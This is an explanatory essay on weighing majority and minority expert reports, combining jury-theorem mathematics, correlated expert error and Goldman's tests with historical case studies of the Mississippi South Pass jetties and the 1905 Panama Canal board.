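# Choosing between majority and minority expert reports in high-stakes technology decisions

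## What a split expert panel tells a government

Governments often give a hard technical question to a panel of engineers, scientists or doctors. The panel usually returns one report, but sometimes its members cannot agree and it returns two. The majority report contains the recommendation that more than half of the panel signs. The minority report contains a separate recommendation from the members who disagree, with their reasons. Many panels include the objection and its reasons in the main report instead of writing a second one, and this is called a recorded dissent.

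The decision-maker, meaning the president, minister, legislature or agency head who must act on the advice, seldom knows the subject as well as anyone on the panel, and so has reason to consider how the experts split. If eight engineers want one design and five want another, that headcount provides some information, and under some assumptions a great deal. But those assumptions often fail, and even a reliable headcount doesn't show how serious each possible mistake would be.

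### Facts, forecasts and value judgements

Suppose a panel splits over a dam. Its members may disagree about a fact, such as whether the rock under the site has cracks, which drilling would settle. They may disagree about a forecast, such as whether the dam will hold for a century. Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, and often nobody ever can, because the government builds only one of the two designs. Or they may disagree about a value judgement, such as whether the electricity is worth flooding a valley. Two engineers can disagree about that even if they accept every number in each other's reports.

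Panels usually vote on a whole proposal, such as "build the dam", rather than on each question behind it, and this can hide what the members think. Suppose thirteen experts agree that a project should go ahead only if it is safe, affordable and needed. Three doubt only that it is safe, three only that it is affordable, three only that it is needed, and four have no doubts. The panel rejects the project 9 to 4, although each condition would have passed 10 to 3. A decision-maker who sees only the 9 to 4 vote won't learn that a majority of the panel rejects each objection.

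The mathematical case for trusting a majority also assumes that a correct answer exists independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* treats this as the field's central philosophical commitment. Physical facts determine which climate experts are right about the temperature in 2100, but the correctness of a parliament's health budget also depends on moral facts, and some critics doubt that such facts exist. According to the entry, a moral standard that a society has built for itself would be enough, provided it was in place before the vote. That may be so, but even if the question about the valley has a right answer, a career in hydraulics doesn't make anyone better at finding it, so a count of hydraulic engineers is poor evidence on it.

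### Condorcet's theorem

The classic argument for trusting the majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that the voters are independent, so learning that one is right makes it no more likely that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three experts, about 94% with thirteen, and more than 99.9% with 101.

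Once a panel has voted, a decision-maker needs the probability that the majority is right given the actual split. Suppose thirteen experts split 8 to 5, as the engineers did over the Panama Canal. If each expert is right 70% of the time and the two options looked equally likely beforehand, each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. The five dissenting votes cancel five of the eight majority votes, leaving three. The odds that the majority is right are therefore (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 93%.

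This calculation depends only on the margin, so a vote of 53 to 50 also gives 93%. But 103 independent experts who were each right 70% of the time would almost never split so evenly, and a sensible reader would conclude that the 70% figure was wrong. A close split is evidence about how hard the question is, as well as about its answer.

### Shared error

Independence is the weakest of Condorcet's assumptions; Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". Even in a secret ballot, two experts who have never met can make the same mistake because they read the same faulty survey, learned the same methods or work for the same industry. Such shared error makes their votes correlate, usually so that when one expert is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

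A standard formula turns the correlation into an effective number of experts, the number of independent experts that the panel is worth. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors. If each error has variance s², the average of n independent errors has variance s²/n, while the average of n correlated errors has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the second equal to the variance for some smaller independent panel gives

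n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, n_eff approaches a ceiling of 1/r. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of how groups of problem-solvers reach reliable answers, gives the example of a thousand-member committee with r at only 0.1, whose vote share is no steadier than that of about ten independent voters. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had worked out the same idea decades earlier, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, for experts who give numerical estimates, such as the earthquake hazard estimates that analysts later averaged for nuclear plants. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, concluded that adding one more correlated expert to such a group usually helps very little.

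For thirteen experts with a correlation r of 0.5, the effective number of independent experts, n_eff, is 13/7, or about 1.9. If the evidence shrinks in the same proportion, the three-vote margin is worth only three sevenths of an independent vote. The odds that the majority is right fall to (7/3)^(3/7), or about 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 59%.

This scaling is a rough approximation, because the formula matches the spread of an average but doesn't guarantee that the odds shrink correspondingly. Suppose the panel's average competence is still 70% and r is still 0.5, but competence varies from question to question, so that some questions mislead nearly everyone. If a beta distribution describes the variation, the 8 to 5 majority is right about 55% of the time, close to the scaled figure. Suppose instead that all thirteen experts copy one leader half the time and think for themselves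 the other half. The correlation is again 0.5, but an 8 to 5 split can arise only when they think for themselves, so the majority's chance of being right returns to 93%. The majority's reliability therefore depends on how the experts came to share their errors as well as on the size of r.

Governments almost never know r, the correlation between their experts' errors. Measuring it requires a panel to answer hundreds of questions with known answers. No commission does this, but a set of AI models can. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine language models acting as judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the set, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic product labelling, 21 AI judges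 were worth about 2.6 effective votes, with errors correlating at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. These figures are not direct evidence about engineers, but one would expect a similar gap between human schools of thought. This suggests that a panel gains more from adding one member with different training than from adding several with the same training.

Shared error also means that adding experts no longer makes the majority almost certain to be right, as Condorcet's theorem would otherwise imply. If some circumstances mislead most experts, enlarging the panel won't correct the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for this, in which the majority's reliability still rises with numbers but levels off at the probability that the shared evidence favours the right answer (plus half the probability that it favours neither).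 *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models committees that approve or reject a proposal, and shows that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality than a divided vote when members err together more on bad proposals than on good ones.

When panel members share their evidence, they become better informed but less independent. If they are still split after a year of joint hearings, the disagreement is more likely to come from a difference in method, judgement or values than from one side not having seen the other's data. A government can find out which only by reading the panel's written reasons.

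### When a minority warning justifies a precaution

A majority that is right 59% of the time is still the better choice if the two possible mistakes are equally harmful, but often they are not. Suppose the five dissenters warn of a disaster that would cause a loss L, and a precaution that costs C would prevent it entirely. If q is the probability of the disaster without the precaution, the average loss from doing nothing is qL, while the precaution costs C whether or not the danger was real. The precaution is worth taking when qL is greater than C, or equivalently when q is greater than C/L, which is called the action threshold.

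In the example, the chance q that the minority is right is about 7% if the experts are independent and about 41% if r is 0.5.

| | Minority right | L = 20C (threshold 5%) | L = 5C (threshold 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 7% | Precaution pays | Precaution does not pay |
| r = 0.5 | 41% | Precaution pays | Precaution pays |

So when the loss is twenty times the cost, the minority's warning is enough, however independent the experts are. When the loss is only five times the cost, the decision depends on the experts' shared error, which nobody has measured.

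Small changes can reverse these verdicts. If one independent expert had changed sides to make the vote 9 to 4, the minority's chance of being right would have fallen to about 1.4%, and the precaution would no longer be worth taking even at L = 20C. A precaution that prevents only half of the loss doubles the threshold from 5% to 10%, which also reverses the verdict for independent experts. Shared error strengthens the case for the precaution. With r at 0.5, the same rough scaling gives even a unanimous panel of thirteen about a 17% chance of being wrong, so a government facing a loss twenty times the precaution's cost might reasonably take the precaution against the advice of every member.

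A simple majority has no special standing in this analysis. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* reaches the same conclusion for the committees it studies, where the relative severity of the two errors determines how many votes the best rule requires. Weighing C against L is largely a value judgement, especially when the loss is in lives and the cost is in money, so it belongs to the decision-maker more than to the panel.

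A serious objection is that each side can often call its own option the precaution. Suppose the thirteen are doctors advising on whether to approve a new drug. The five who fear its side effects call withholding it the cautious course. The eight reply that patients are dying now, and that approval is the precaution against those deaths. Both descriptions are fair, and the simple threshold leads to opposite decisions depending on which one the government adopts first.

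Estimating the loss from each mistake removes the ambiguity. Let q be the probability that the minority is right, A the loss from following the majority when the minority is right, and B the loss from following the minority when the majority is right. The government should side with the minority when qA exceeds (1 − q)B, or when q is above B/(A + B). If A and B are equal, the threshold is 50% and the government should follow the side more likely to be right. For an ordinary precaution that costs C and prevents a loss of L, A is L − C and B is C, so the threshold is again C/L. Reversibility, meaning how easily a government can undo or change a decision that proves wrong, affects both A and B, since a mistake that can be corrected next year does less damage than a permanent one. This does not fully answer the objection, because two camps that disagree about the drug will probably disagree about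 A and B as well. The argument then moves from the odds to the losses, but both losses are at least stated explicitly.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

The arithmetic so far assumed that p and r were known. In practice, a decision-maker outside the field has to judge which experts are reliable and which are merely repeating each other. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to judge between two rival authorities.

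One is the arguments themselves. Most of an expert's premises are "esoteric", Goldman's word for claims whose truth a layperson cannot check, so a layperson usually cannot weigh the arguments directly. But a layperson can sometimes see whether each side answers the other. If one side rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some sign that the first knows the subject better. Goldman warns that a quick, smooth delivery may reflect coaching. A government can judge these exchanges better than a juror can, because it can demand written replies and read them slowly.

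The next test is how many other experts agree, and Goldman's treatment of it is the most useful part of the paper for split panels. Suppose expert X believes a claim, and expert Y then says the same. Y's agreement should raise a listener's confidence only by the ratio

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) / P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false).

If Y blindly follows X, Y agrees with X with probability 1 whether the claim is true or false. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so Y's vote adds no evidence. The same holds if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same for true and false claims. Y's vote adds evidence when Y had some way of catching X's mistake, for instance by running a separate experiment or looking for flaws in X's reasoning.

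Goldman allows that near-unanimity among many working scientists may carry weight, because he expects them to be critical of one another. When the numbers are more even, he thinks a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. In the 8 to 5 panel, if the errors of the eight correlate at 0.5 while the five are independent of them and of each other, the same rough scaling as before makes the eight worth about 1.8 votes against five. The minority then has about a 94% probability of being right. But it is hard to know when a panel is like this. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should presume experts are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field so often take their views from the same third parties.

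Credentials and ratings by other experts are a third kind of evidence. Goldman points out that they rest on agreement too, since established members of a field certify those who have mastered its methods and accept its basic claims. Credentials and ratings therefore reflect any errors the field shares. They also seldom distinguish the two sides of a government panel, because every member has them.

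Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies' choices about which drugs to study could explain part of that gap, but a decision-maker would be foolish to ignore it. Comparing experts' interests fails when both sides have something to gain, and it fails worse when a whole discipline leans one way, because there is then no unbiased expert to compare against.

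Goldman thinks that past track records may be the layperson's best evidence. For example, only astronomers can now predict an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to check the prediction. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right has shown real knowledge and can then vouch for other experts. Unlike a juror, a government can collect the records of rival experts with some effort, but for a technology that nobody has built before, those records will concern easier or different questions.

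Goldman himself called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves and that Goldman had good reasons to judge the experts instead of the issue, but it argues for giving up the project altogether. That seems too strong for governments, which can commission a second review or ask each side what would change its mind, but it is a fair warning against deciding by one's impression of the witnesses.

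### The surprisingly popular answer

Goldman's layperson judges the experts from outside. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, instead ask each respondent for their own answer and for the share of others they expect to give each answer. Their method then selects the answer that is more popular than respondents predicted.

Their leading example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but a minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree, and even those who say no expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction of the yes vote is therefore higher than the actual vote, which makes "no", the correct answer, the surprisingly popular one.

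Asking people how confident they are is no substitute for asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of ideal respondents vote yes, every yes-voter is two-thirds confident and every no-voter is five-sixths confident. The correct answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, so no rule that uses only votes and confidences can get both right. The average predicted yes-vote, calculated from the paper's numbers, is about 81% for the first question and about 42% for the second. The actual 67% is therefore lower than predicted when the correct answer is no and higher than predicted when it is yes.

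Researchers tested the method on 490 yes-or-no items. Students at MIT and Princeton judged statements about American state capitals, online workers answered general-knowledge questions, 25 dermatologists looked at photographs of skin lesions, and art professionals and graduate students priced twentieth-century artworks. Across all items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted near-even splits, which gave the method little information to use. On items where the researchers also recorded confidence, it made about 24% fewer errors than voting weighted by confidence. Its advantage over choosing the answer with the highest average confidence was similar in size but not statistically significant.

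With the art prices, the method partly corrects the kind of shared error that weakens an expert panel. Everyone knows that most paintings sell for modest sums, and each person who relies on that knowledge votes "cheap", so the vote counts a single shared belief many times. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The method uses the predictions to identify the shared belief and discount it, so in effect about 25% of the votes became enough for a verdict of "expensive".

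The method works only if respondents give their answers and predictions before they know how the others voted. After months of joint meetings, thirteen panel members know that the vote is 8 to 5, so their predictions will match the count and no answer can prove more popular than predicted. A government that wanted to use the method would have to question the members privately at the outset. It would also have to guard against members who help a favoured option by falsely predicting that few others will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest a scoring system that rewards honest answers, but a reward may matter little to an engineer who has staked a career on one design. The method suits short lists of options. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, found that applying it directly to a full ranking of alternatives requires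 too much information from each person, although partial predictions still improved on ordinary voting.

Forecasts are the more serious limitation. The researchers could look up the answer to every item in the 2017 tests, using a map, a biopsy or a sale price. The theory also covers questions without known answers, but for those it identifies only the best answer given the respondents' evidence, and evidence about a new technology may be thin or may mislead everybody. Prelec and colleagues recommend wording the question to reflect this, so a panel would be asked whether a design is more likely than not to fail, given current evidence. A knowledgeable minority could rightly prevail by answering yes, and the design could still stand for a hundred years.

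## The Mississippi jetties, 1874-1879

In the 1870s two boards of engineers gave the United States Congress opposite advice about the mouth of the Mississippi, and Congress found a way to test the disputed forecast within a few years. The river carries more than 275 million cubic yards of solid matter to the Gulf of Mexico each year. About ninety miles below New Orleans it divides into outlets called passes. Each pass takes only part of the flow, so the current slows, and it slows again when it meets the Gulf. Slower water holds less mud and sand, so the river drops some of it there and builds sandbars. Invention & Technology's *Eads South Pass Navigation Works* gives depths as shallow as eight feet. In February 1869 a steamship ran aground on one of the bars, and *A Referendum on the River* (Kelman, 2013) reports that the blockade lasted nearly a month.

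### Canal or jetties

The Army Corps of Engineers, which was responsible for the passes, preferred dredging at first. Its leaders thought a canal would cost too much even if it was feasible, so they sent a dredge boat, the *Essayons*, which failed to keep the channel deep. In March 1873 Charles Howell, the officer in charge, gave up on dredging and called for a canal that would let ships leave the river above the passes and reach the Gulf without crossing a bar. The plan was expensive, but it did not depend on any theory of how the river moved mud.

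New Orleans merchants and Andrew Humphreys, the head of the Corps, wanted the canal. Humphreys had led a survey of the lower river that began in 1850. He and Henry Abbot published the resulting book in 1861, and it won worldwide praise, according to Invention & Technology's *Eads Vs. The Mississippi And The Army*.

James Eads, a self-taught engineer from St. Louis, wanted jetties instead. These were two parallel walls that would carry the banks of a pass out across the bar, so that the river stayed narrow until it reached deep water. The basic hydraulics are simple. If a flow Q moves through a channel of width w and depth d, its average speed is

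v = Q / (wd).

If jetties halve the width of a channel, the same flow has to move twice as fast. Eads held that a current always carries as much sediment as its speed and depth allow, so a faster current would pick up more material from the bed and deepen the channel until the water had slowed enough to stop scouring. If the old speed was the stable one, the depth would roughly double. This assumes that the flow stays the same, but a river with several outlets can send more of its water down the others.

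Eads's critics attacked the sediment theory by citing General George Meade, who had reported that the river also rolled material along its bed at the bar. If so, the load did not depend only on what the water could hold in suspension, and the jetties might push the material further out and start a new bar beyond their ends. Neither Humphreys nor Eads clearly claimed to have observed the bed there. The critics also pointed to disappointing jetties in Europe, and the Corps had made a feeble attempt at jetties just before the Civil War.

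The experts disagreed about a fact (the rolling of material at the bar) and a forecast (whether a scoured channel would last). They disagreed much less about values, since nearly everyone wanted a deep, permanent route to the sea.

An outsider using Goldman's tests would have had trouble choosing between the two men. Humphreys had the credentials and the data, but he also had the Corps's standing to defend against a growing profession of civilian engineers. Eads had spent years walking the riverbed in a diving bell to salvage wrecks, and he was finishing a bridge at St. Louis that many had thought impossible. But he wanted the contract, and New Orleans merchants suspected him of serving a rival city. The two men had also quarrelled over the bridge. Humphreys had declared it a threat to river traffic, and President Grant had told the Secretary of War to drop the matter.

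### Two boards and two majorities

The Corps convened a board of its own officers, which reported in 1874 that a canal was the only hope for free navigation. The board is usually said to have split 6 to 1, with John Barnard, a senior Army engineer, dissenting in favour of jetties. Congress then created a second board with three Army engineers, three civilian engineers and, to break any tie, a member of the Coast Survey, the federal mapping agency. Its members went to Europe to look at jetties. This board is usually said to have favoured jetties, also by 6 to 1.

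If each engineer judged independently and was right 70% of the time, a 6 to 1 vote would give the majority odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. Congress would then have been almost 99% sure of the canal after the first report, and equally sure of jetties if it had seen only the second. Pooled, the two boards split 7 to 7. Two such lopsided votes in opposite directions are strong evidence that the members of at least one board shared an error.

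The first board is more likely to have deferred to its chief, Humphreys. Its members all belonged to his corps, and he had staked his reputation on his own account of the river. Kelman writes that Humphreys devoted the rest of his career to protecting his own reputation and that of Army engineers. By Goldman's reasoning, an officer's vote added no evidence if he would have backed Humphreys whether or not Humphreys was right. Barnard's dissent was probably stronger evidence than any single vote on the other side, though one vote could hardly settle the matter.

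The second board voted 6 to 1 for jetties, so at least two of its three Army engineers supported them. The divide between soldiers and civilians therefore can't be the whole explanation for why this board reached a different answer from the first. It probably mattered that Congress had created the second board and that Army engineers were no longer deliberating only among themselves.

The members also had new evidence. They had inspected European jetties and could judge whether the failures were due to a wrong principle or to builders' mistakes, but they could not learn from the trip whether the Mississippi rolled mud along its bed.

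Eads had meanwhile offered Congress a "no cure, no pay" bargain, under which the government would owe him nothing unless the jetties worked. This changed the question for Congress from whether he was right to what it would lose by letting him try. Eads wanted to build at Southwest Pass, but Congress gave him the smaller and shallower South Pass, so that a failure would leave Southwest Pass as it was. Because the evidence, the panel's members and the question all changed within about a year, nobody can say how much each contributed to the second panel's disagreement with the first. A government that wants to learn why two panels disagree would do better to give both the same question and evidence, which also applies to the second review of the Panama Canal plans.

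### The act of March 1875

The contract, printed in the U.S. Congress's *Public Acts of the Forty-Third Congress of the United States*, became law on 3 March 1875. Eads had eight months to start work and thirty months to reach a depth of 20 feet. After that he had to deepen the channel by at least two feet a year until it reached 26 feet. If he missed a deadline, Congress could cancel the agreement, and if he was twelve months late, the agreement lapsed automatically.

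| Depth and minimum width | On reaching it | After holding it for 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ft by 200 ft | $500,000 | – |
| 22 ft by 200 ft | $500,000 | – |
| 24 ft by 250 ft | $500,000 | $250,000 plus 5% interest |
| 26 ft by 300 ft | $500,000 | $250,000 plus 5% interest |
| 28 ft by 350 ft | $500,000 | $250,000 plus 6% interest |
| 30 ft by 350 ft | $500,000 | $500,000 plus 5% interest |

These payments total $4.25 million. Eads would earn another $1 million at 30 feet, but the government would keep it as security and pay him 5% interest. He would receive half after maintaining the full channel for ten years and the rest after ten more. For those twenty years he would also get $100,000 a year for maintenance, except for any period when the channel fell short. Kelman gives 28 feet as the depth for the full fee, but the act requires 30. More than half of the $5.25 million depended on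 reaching the last two depths in the table.

The act left the design to Eads and ruled out federal liability for his losses, but it required official measurement of the results. The Coast Survey was to map the pass and the bar as soon as practicable, and an engineer officer chosen by the Secretary of War would certify each depth and width. If the Secretary thought the works were too weak to last, the President would appoint an Army officer, a naval officer and a civilian to inspect them. If they reported against the works, payment would be suspended until Congress decided otherwise.

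The contract could be worth signing even if the jetties would probably fail. The threshold for siding with a minority is B/(A + B), where A is the loss from wrongly following the majority and B is the loss from wrongly following the minority. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%. Suppose the contract shifts nine tenths of B from the government to Eads. The threshold then falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. After the first board's 6 to 1 vote, the minority's chance of being right would be about 1.4% if the seven engineers were independent, but about 26% under the rough scaling for an error correlation of 0.5. The second figure is above the 9% threshold, so on that assumption Congress had reason to try the jetties before hearing from another board.

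The remaining tenth represents losses the contract could not shift, chiefly delay. Southwest Pass still had its sandbar, and if the jetties had failed, New Orleans would have waited years for a canal. Twenty-seven of the city's leading businessmen asked Eads to give up the plan. Their objection was reasonable, because the act protected the Treasury but not the merchants.

### Whether Eads met the terms

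Eads had to raise the money before the government owed him anything. He promised shareholders double their investment plus 10% if the jetties worked. If that meant $2.10 for each dollar, and shareholders would have lost their whole investment if the jetties failed, they needed about a 48% chance of success to break even on average, ignoring the wait for payment. Investors were still hard to keep, partly because Humphreys and his subordinates kept attacking the project.

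Workers drove two lines of piles about a thousand feet apart and sank willow mattresses between them, which the river filled with silt. In April 1876, during a boat trip Eads had arranged for investors, a representative of the Corps came aboard and spread word that a new bar had formed beyond the jetties, the failure that the critics' theory implied. Eads responded in May by having the steamship *Hudson*, which drew more than 14 feet, come through on a falling tide. The passage was good publicity, but it did not show that the channel had the 20 feet he needed for his first payment.

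More than 1,500 vessels used the pass between July 1877 and July 1878. Eads finished the jetties in mid-1879, and Dunn, in *The South Pass Jetties of the Mississippi*, records that they maintained a 30-foot channel. The width is less clear. The 1875 act required 350 feet, but the Coastal Hydraulics Laboratory's *South Pass Jetties* describes a channel 26 feet deep and 200 feet wide. The two descriptions could both be accurate if the river was 30 feet deep only along the middle. If so, Eads achieved the promised depth but not the promised width, and Congress accepted less than it had first demanded.

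Congress had also eased the payment terms. *An act making appropriations for the construction, repair, preservation, and completion* of river and harbour works, passed in March 1879, refers to a law of June 1878 that gave Eads $500,000 in monthly instalments against certified spending on labour and materials. Paying for work as it is done leaves more of the risk with the public than paying only when the channel reaches a given depth. Contracts that pay by results often have this weakness, because a government that wants the work finished may not let the contractor run out of cash halfway.

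Eads's *Discussion of the paper of E.L. Corthell* shows that in 1885, after the jetties were finished, he was still answering statements that three Army engineers had made to Congress about them. But the minority of the first board had been right on the main forecast. The channel stayed open, and the maintenance contract ran until January 1901, long after Eads's death in 1887. *33 USC 602* then put the Army in charge of maintenance, with a limit of $100,000 a year, the same sum that Eads had been promised.

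Goods shipped from St. Louis through New Orleans to Europe rose from 6,875 tons in 1875 to 453,681 tons in 1880. Lasting changes in trade can't all be credited to the jetties, since the railroads soon cut their rates and won grain back. Eads seems to have been right about the site. He had expected large ships to outgrow South Pass, and the port later needed a deeper channel, for which engineers again built jetties.

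Eads's success with the jetties harmed flood control. In 1879 he joined the new Mississippi River Commission, whose reports soon suggested that levees, like jetties, would make the river scour its bed and lower its floods. Nobody had tested that claim at South Pass. Charles Ellet, a civilian engineer who surveyed the river around 1850, had warned that levees made floods worse, but New Orleans went on to rely on levees alone. Kelman blames the jetties for some of the overconfidence in levees. Their success gave Eads authority in the levee dispute, although South Pass provided much weaker evidence about levees than about jetties.

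### When payment by results can settle a dispute

Congress could use this contract because soundings would show within thirty months whether Eads had reached a depth of 20 feet. Many expert disputes have no such early test. Three years without a failure do not establish that a dam will stand for a hundred, and a decade of safe operation is little evidence of how a plant would withstand an earthquake expected once in ten thousand years. Governments can tie payment to an early indicator instead, but the experts may disagree about whether it predicts the outcome. Such contracts also depend on honest measurement. The certifying officer at South Pass answered to the War Department, which also housed the Corps, so Eads depended partly on his opponents' institution for his pay.

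The trial must also be able to fail without doing much harm. South Pass suited this well because ships had another route, and the act forbade Eads to obstruct navigation in the pass itself. Even so, an outbreak of yellow fever killed eleven people at the site, and the contract's depth clauses could not shift that loss to Eads. The failure of a new drug or weapon may expose far more people to harm, and a refund would not help them.

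Eads could bear a loss better than most people. According to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024), he lost his whole fortune in an early business, was left $25,000 in debt, and started again with $1,500 borrowed from his creditors. By the 1870s he was rich and could attract other people's capital. The gamble succeeded, and according to *James B. Eads*, a biography by Louis How, it "paid him well". Few members of an expert panel have that kind of wealth or backing. Barnard, the dissenter on the first board, was a salaried officer, and his view got a trial only because a wealthy outsider shared it. If Congress had relied on payment by results alone, a correct dissenter without a backer would have got nowhere. Payment by results can also attract promoters who risk mostly investors' money and may accept a contract they expect to fail.

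Of these conditions, an early result and a dissenter with money are probably missing most often. Payment by results is also little use to a minority that wants the government to stop a project. Eads proposed to build something and could be paid when it worked, but an engineer who warns that a dam will collapse is not offering any work to be paid for. The warning can be fully tested only by building the dam and waiting to see whether it collapses.

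## The Panama Canal, 1905-1914

Payment by results could not have settled the dispute over the Panama Canal, because the canal would take about a decade to dig and the United States would dig only one. In 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt asked thirteen engineers which kind of canal to build. Eight recommended a channel at sea level, and five recommended locks, which would lift ships to an artificial lake 85 feet above the sea and lower them again on the other side. Roosevelt and Congress chose the minority's plan, and the canal opened on 15 August 1914, according to the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *Panama Canal* (2025). Nobody built the sea-level canal for comparison, though the lock canal's success has made the minority look right.

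### Who sat on the board

A sea-level canal had already failed at Panama. In 1879 Ferdinand de Lesseps, the promoter of the Suez Canal, called an international congress that voted for one. Dryden's *The American Type of Isthmian Canal* (1915), a New Jersey senator's June 1906 speech in favour of locks, gives the vote as 75 to 8 and adds that only one or two of the French engineers present had ever been to the isthmus. De Lesseps's company dug from 1883 until its money ran out in 1888. According to *Deep Cut*, a history of the plans for a sea-level canal, malaria and yellow fever killed 25,000 workers, and heavy rain made the clay-streaked soil more likely to collapse. A successor company asked a technical committee to start again, and in 1898, after more than two years of study, the committee unanimously recommended locks. An American commission also chose locks in 1901, estimating that a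 sea-level canal would cost about $250 million and take nearly twice as long to build as one with locks.

The United States took over the canal works in May 1904. That winter two members of its new commission, William Burr and William Barclay Parsons, went to the isthmus and conferred with a third, George Davis, who was stationed there. In February 1905 they recommended a sea-level canal. Grunsky, an engineer on the same commission, recalled in *The Type of the Panama Canal* (1909) that the commission had told them to bring back their data, and that their report arrived without it. He leaned towards sea level himself but would not endorse the plan without the data.

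In March Roosevelt told his Secretary of War, William Howard Taft, that he wanted the country's best engineers to assess one of the canal proposals, according to the catalogue entry for *Letter from Theodore Roosevelt to William H. Taft* (1905). The board he named in June also included five Europeans.

| Member | Post | Earlier recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| **For sea level** | | |
| George Davis (chairman) | Retired Army general | Sea level, 1905 |
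| William Burr | Professor, Columbia University | Locks, 1901; sea level, 1905 |
| William Barclay Parsons | Chief engineer, New York subway | Sea level, 1905 |
| William Henry Hunter | Chief engineer, Manchester Ship Canal | Locks, 1898 |
| E. Quellennec | Consulting engineer, Suez Canal Company | – |
| Adolphe Guérard | French inspector general of public works | – |
| Eugen Tincauzer | Prussian government engineer | – |
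| J. W. Welcker | Dutch state waterways engineer | – |
| **For locks** | | |
| Alfred Noble | Railway chief engineer | Locks, 1901 |
| Henry Abbot | Retired Army general | Locks, 1898 |
| Frederic Stearns | Chief engineer, Boston water and sewerage board | – |
| Joseph Ripley | Superintendent, Sault Ste. Marie Canal | – |
| Isham Randolph | Chief engineer, Chicago sanitary district | – |

Five members were defending a position they had already taken in an official report: Davis, Burr and Parsons on one side, and Noble and Abbot (Humphreys's co-author on the Mississippi book) on the other. The other eight voted 5 to 3, with all the Europeans opposing the three remaining Americans.

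Hunter and Burr had both supported locks before. Hunter explained that he had advised the French company when it was short of time and money, and that he could not give the same advice to the United States. His change of mind therefore reflects how much time and money each client had, and is only weak evidence about the ground at Panama.

The full board held 27 meetings in 85 days and spent six days on the isthmus. On 16 September, before the board sailed, Hunter moved to set up a committee to prepare a sea-level plan. The lock plan did not get its own committee until 3 October, and Dryden took the delay as a sign of bias. He also claimed that the lock committee began work on the voyage home, when it was too late to send for papers. Another senator told him that the board sailed on 28 September. If that date was correct, Dryden's claim can't be right, because the board could not have reached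 Panama, spent six days there and left again by 3 October.

A better criticism is that only supporters of each plan sat on the committee that prepared it. Dryden found no sign in the minutes that the full board had debated the minority report on its merits. An outsider reading the reports would therefore have learned less than usual from how well each side answered the other.

### What each side claimed

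The majority's canal would have been 40 feet deep and at least 150 feet wide at the bottom, with a single lock at the Pacific end to hold back the tide. The minority proposed an earth dam at Gatun, near the Atlantic coast, which would turn the Chagres river valley into a lake and let ships cross much of the isthmus on open water. The whole board agreed that either type of canal was feasible.

| Issue | Majority (sea level) | Minority (locks) | Type of claim |
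|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | Under $250 million | $139.7 million | Estimate |
| Construction time | 12 to 13 years | About six years less than sea level | Estimate |
| Lock accidents | Could close the canal for years | Small risk in a well-equipped lock | Forecast |
| Channel width | Ample, since Suez is narrower | Lake safer and faster for large ships | Forecast |
| Chagres river | Hold it back with a dam at Gamboa | Let it fill the lake | Forecast |
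| Gatun dam | Unsafe on deep silt | Safe if built wide enough | Forecast |
| Culebra slopes | Will stand in a deeper cut | Less digging, so less exposure | Forecast |
| Importance of extra money and time | Minor for a permanent work | Too great to neglect | Value judgement |

The time estimates were closer than they look. The full board estimated that a lock canal with its lake at 60 feet would take 10 to 11 years, only about two years less than a sea-level canal. The minority's six-year saving was for its own plan, which needed less digging because its lake was at 85 feet.

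The majority cited three collisions between ships and lock gates in nine years at the Soo, the busy lock canal at Sault Ste. Marie on the Great Lakes, and three more at Manchester. Dryden replied that the Soo had had only three accidents in more than fifty years, none of them serious. Both claims could be true if all three Soo accidents happened within the majority's nine years. Parsons argued that a ship breaking through the much larger gates at Panama could release the lake and close the canal for one to five years, and that the damage would wipe out the cost difference between the two plans.

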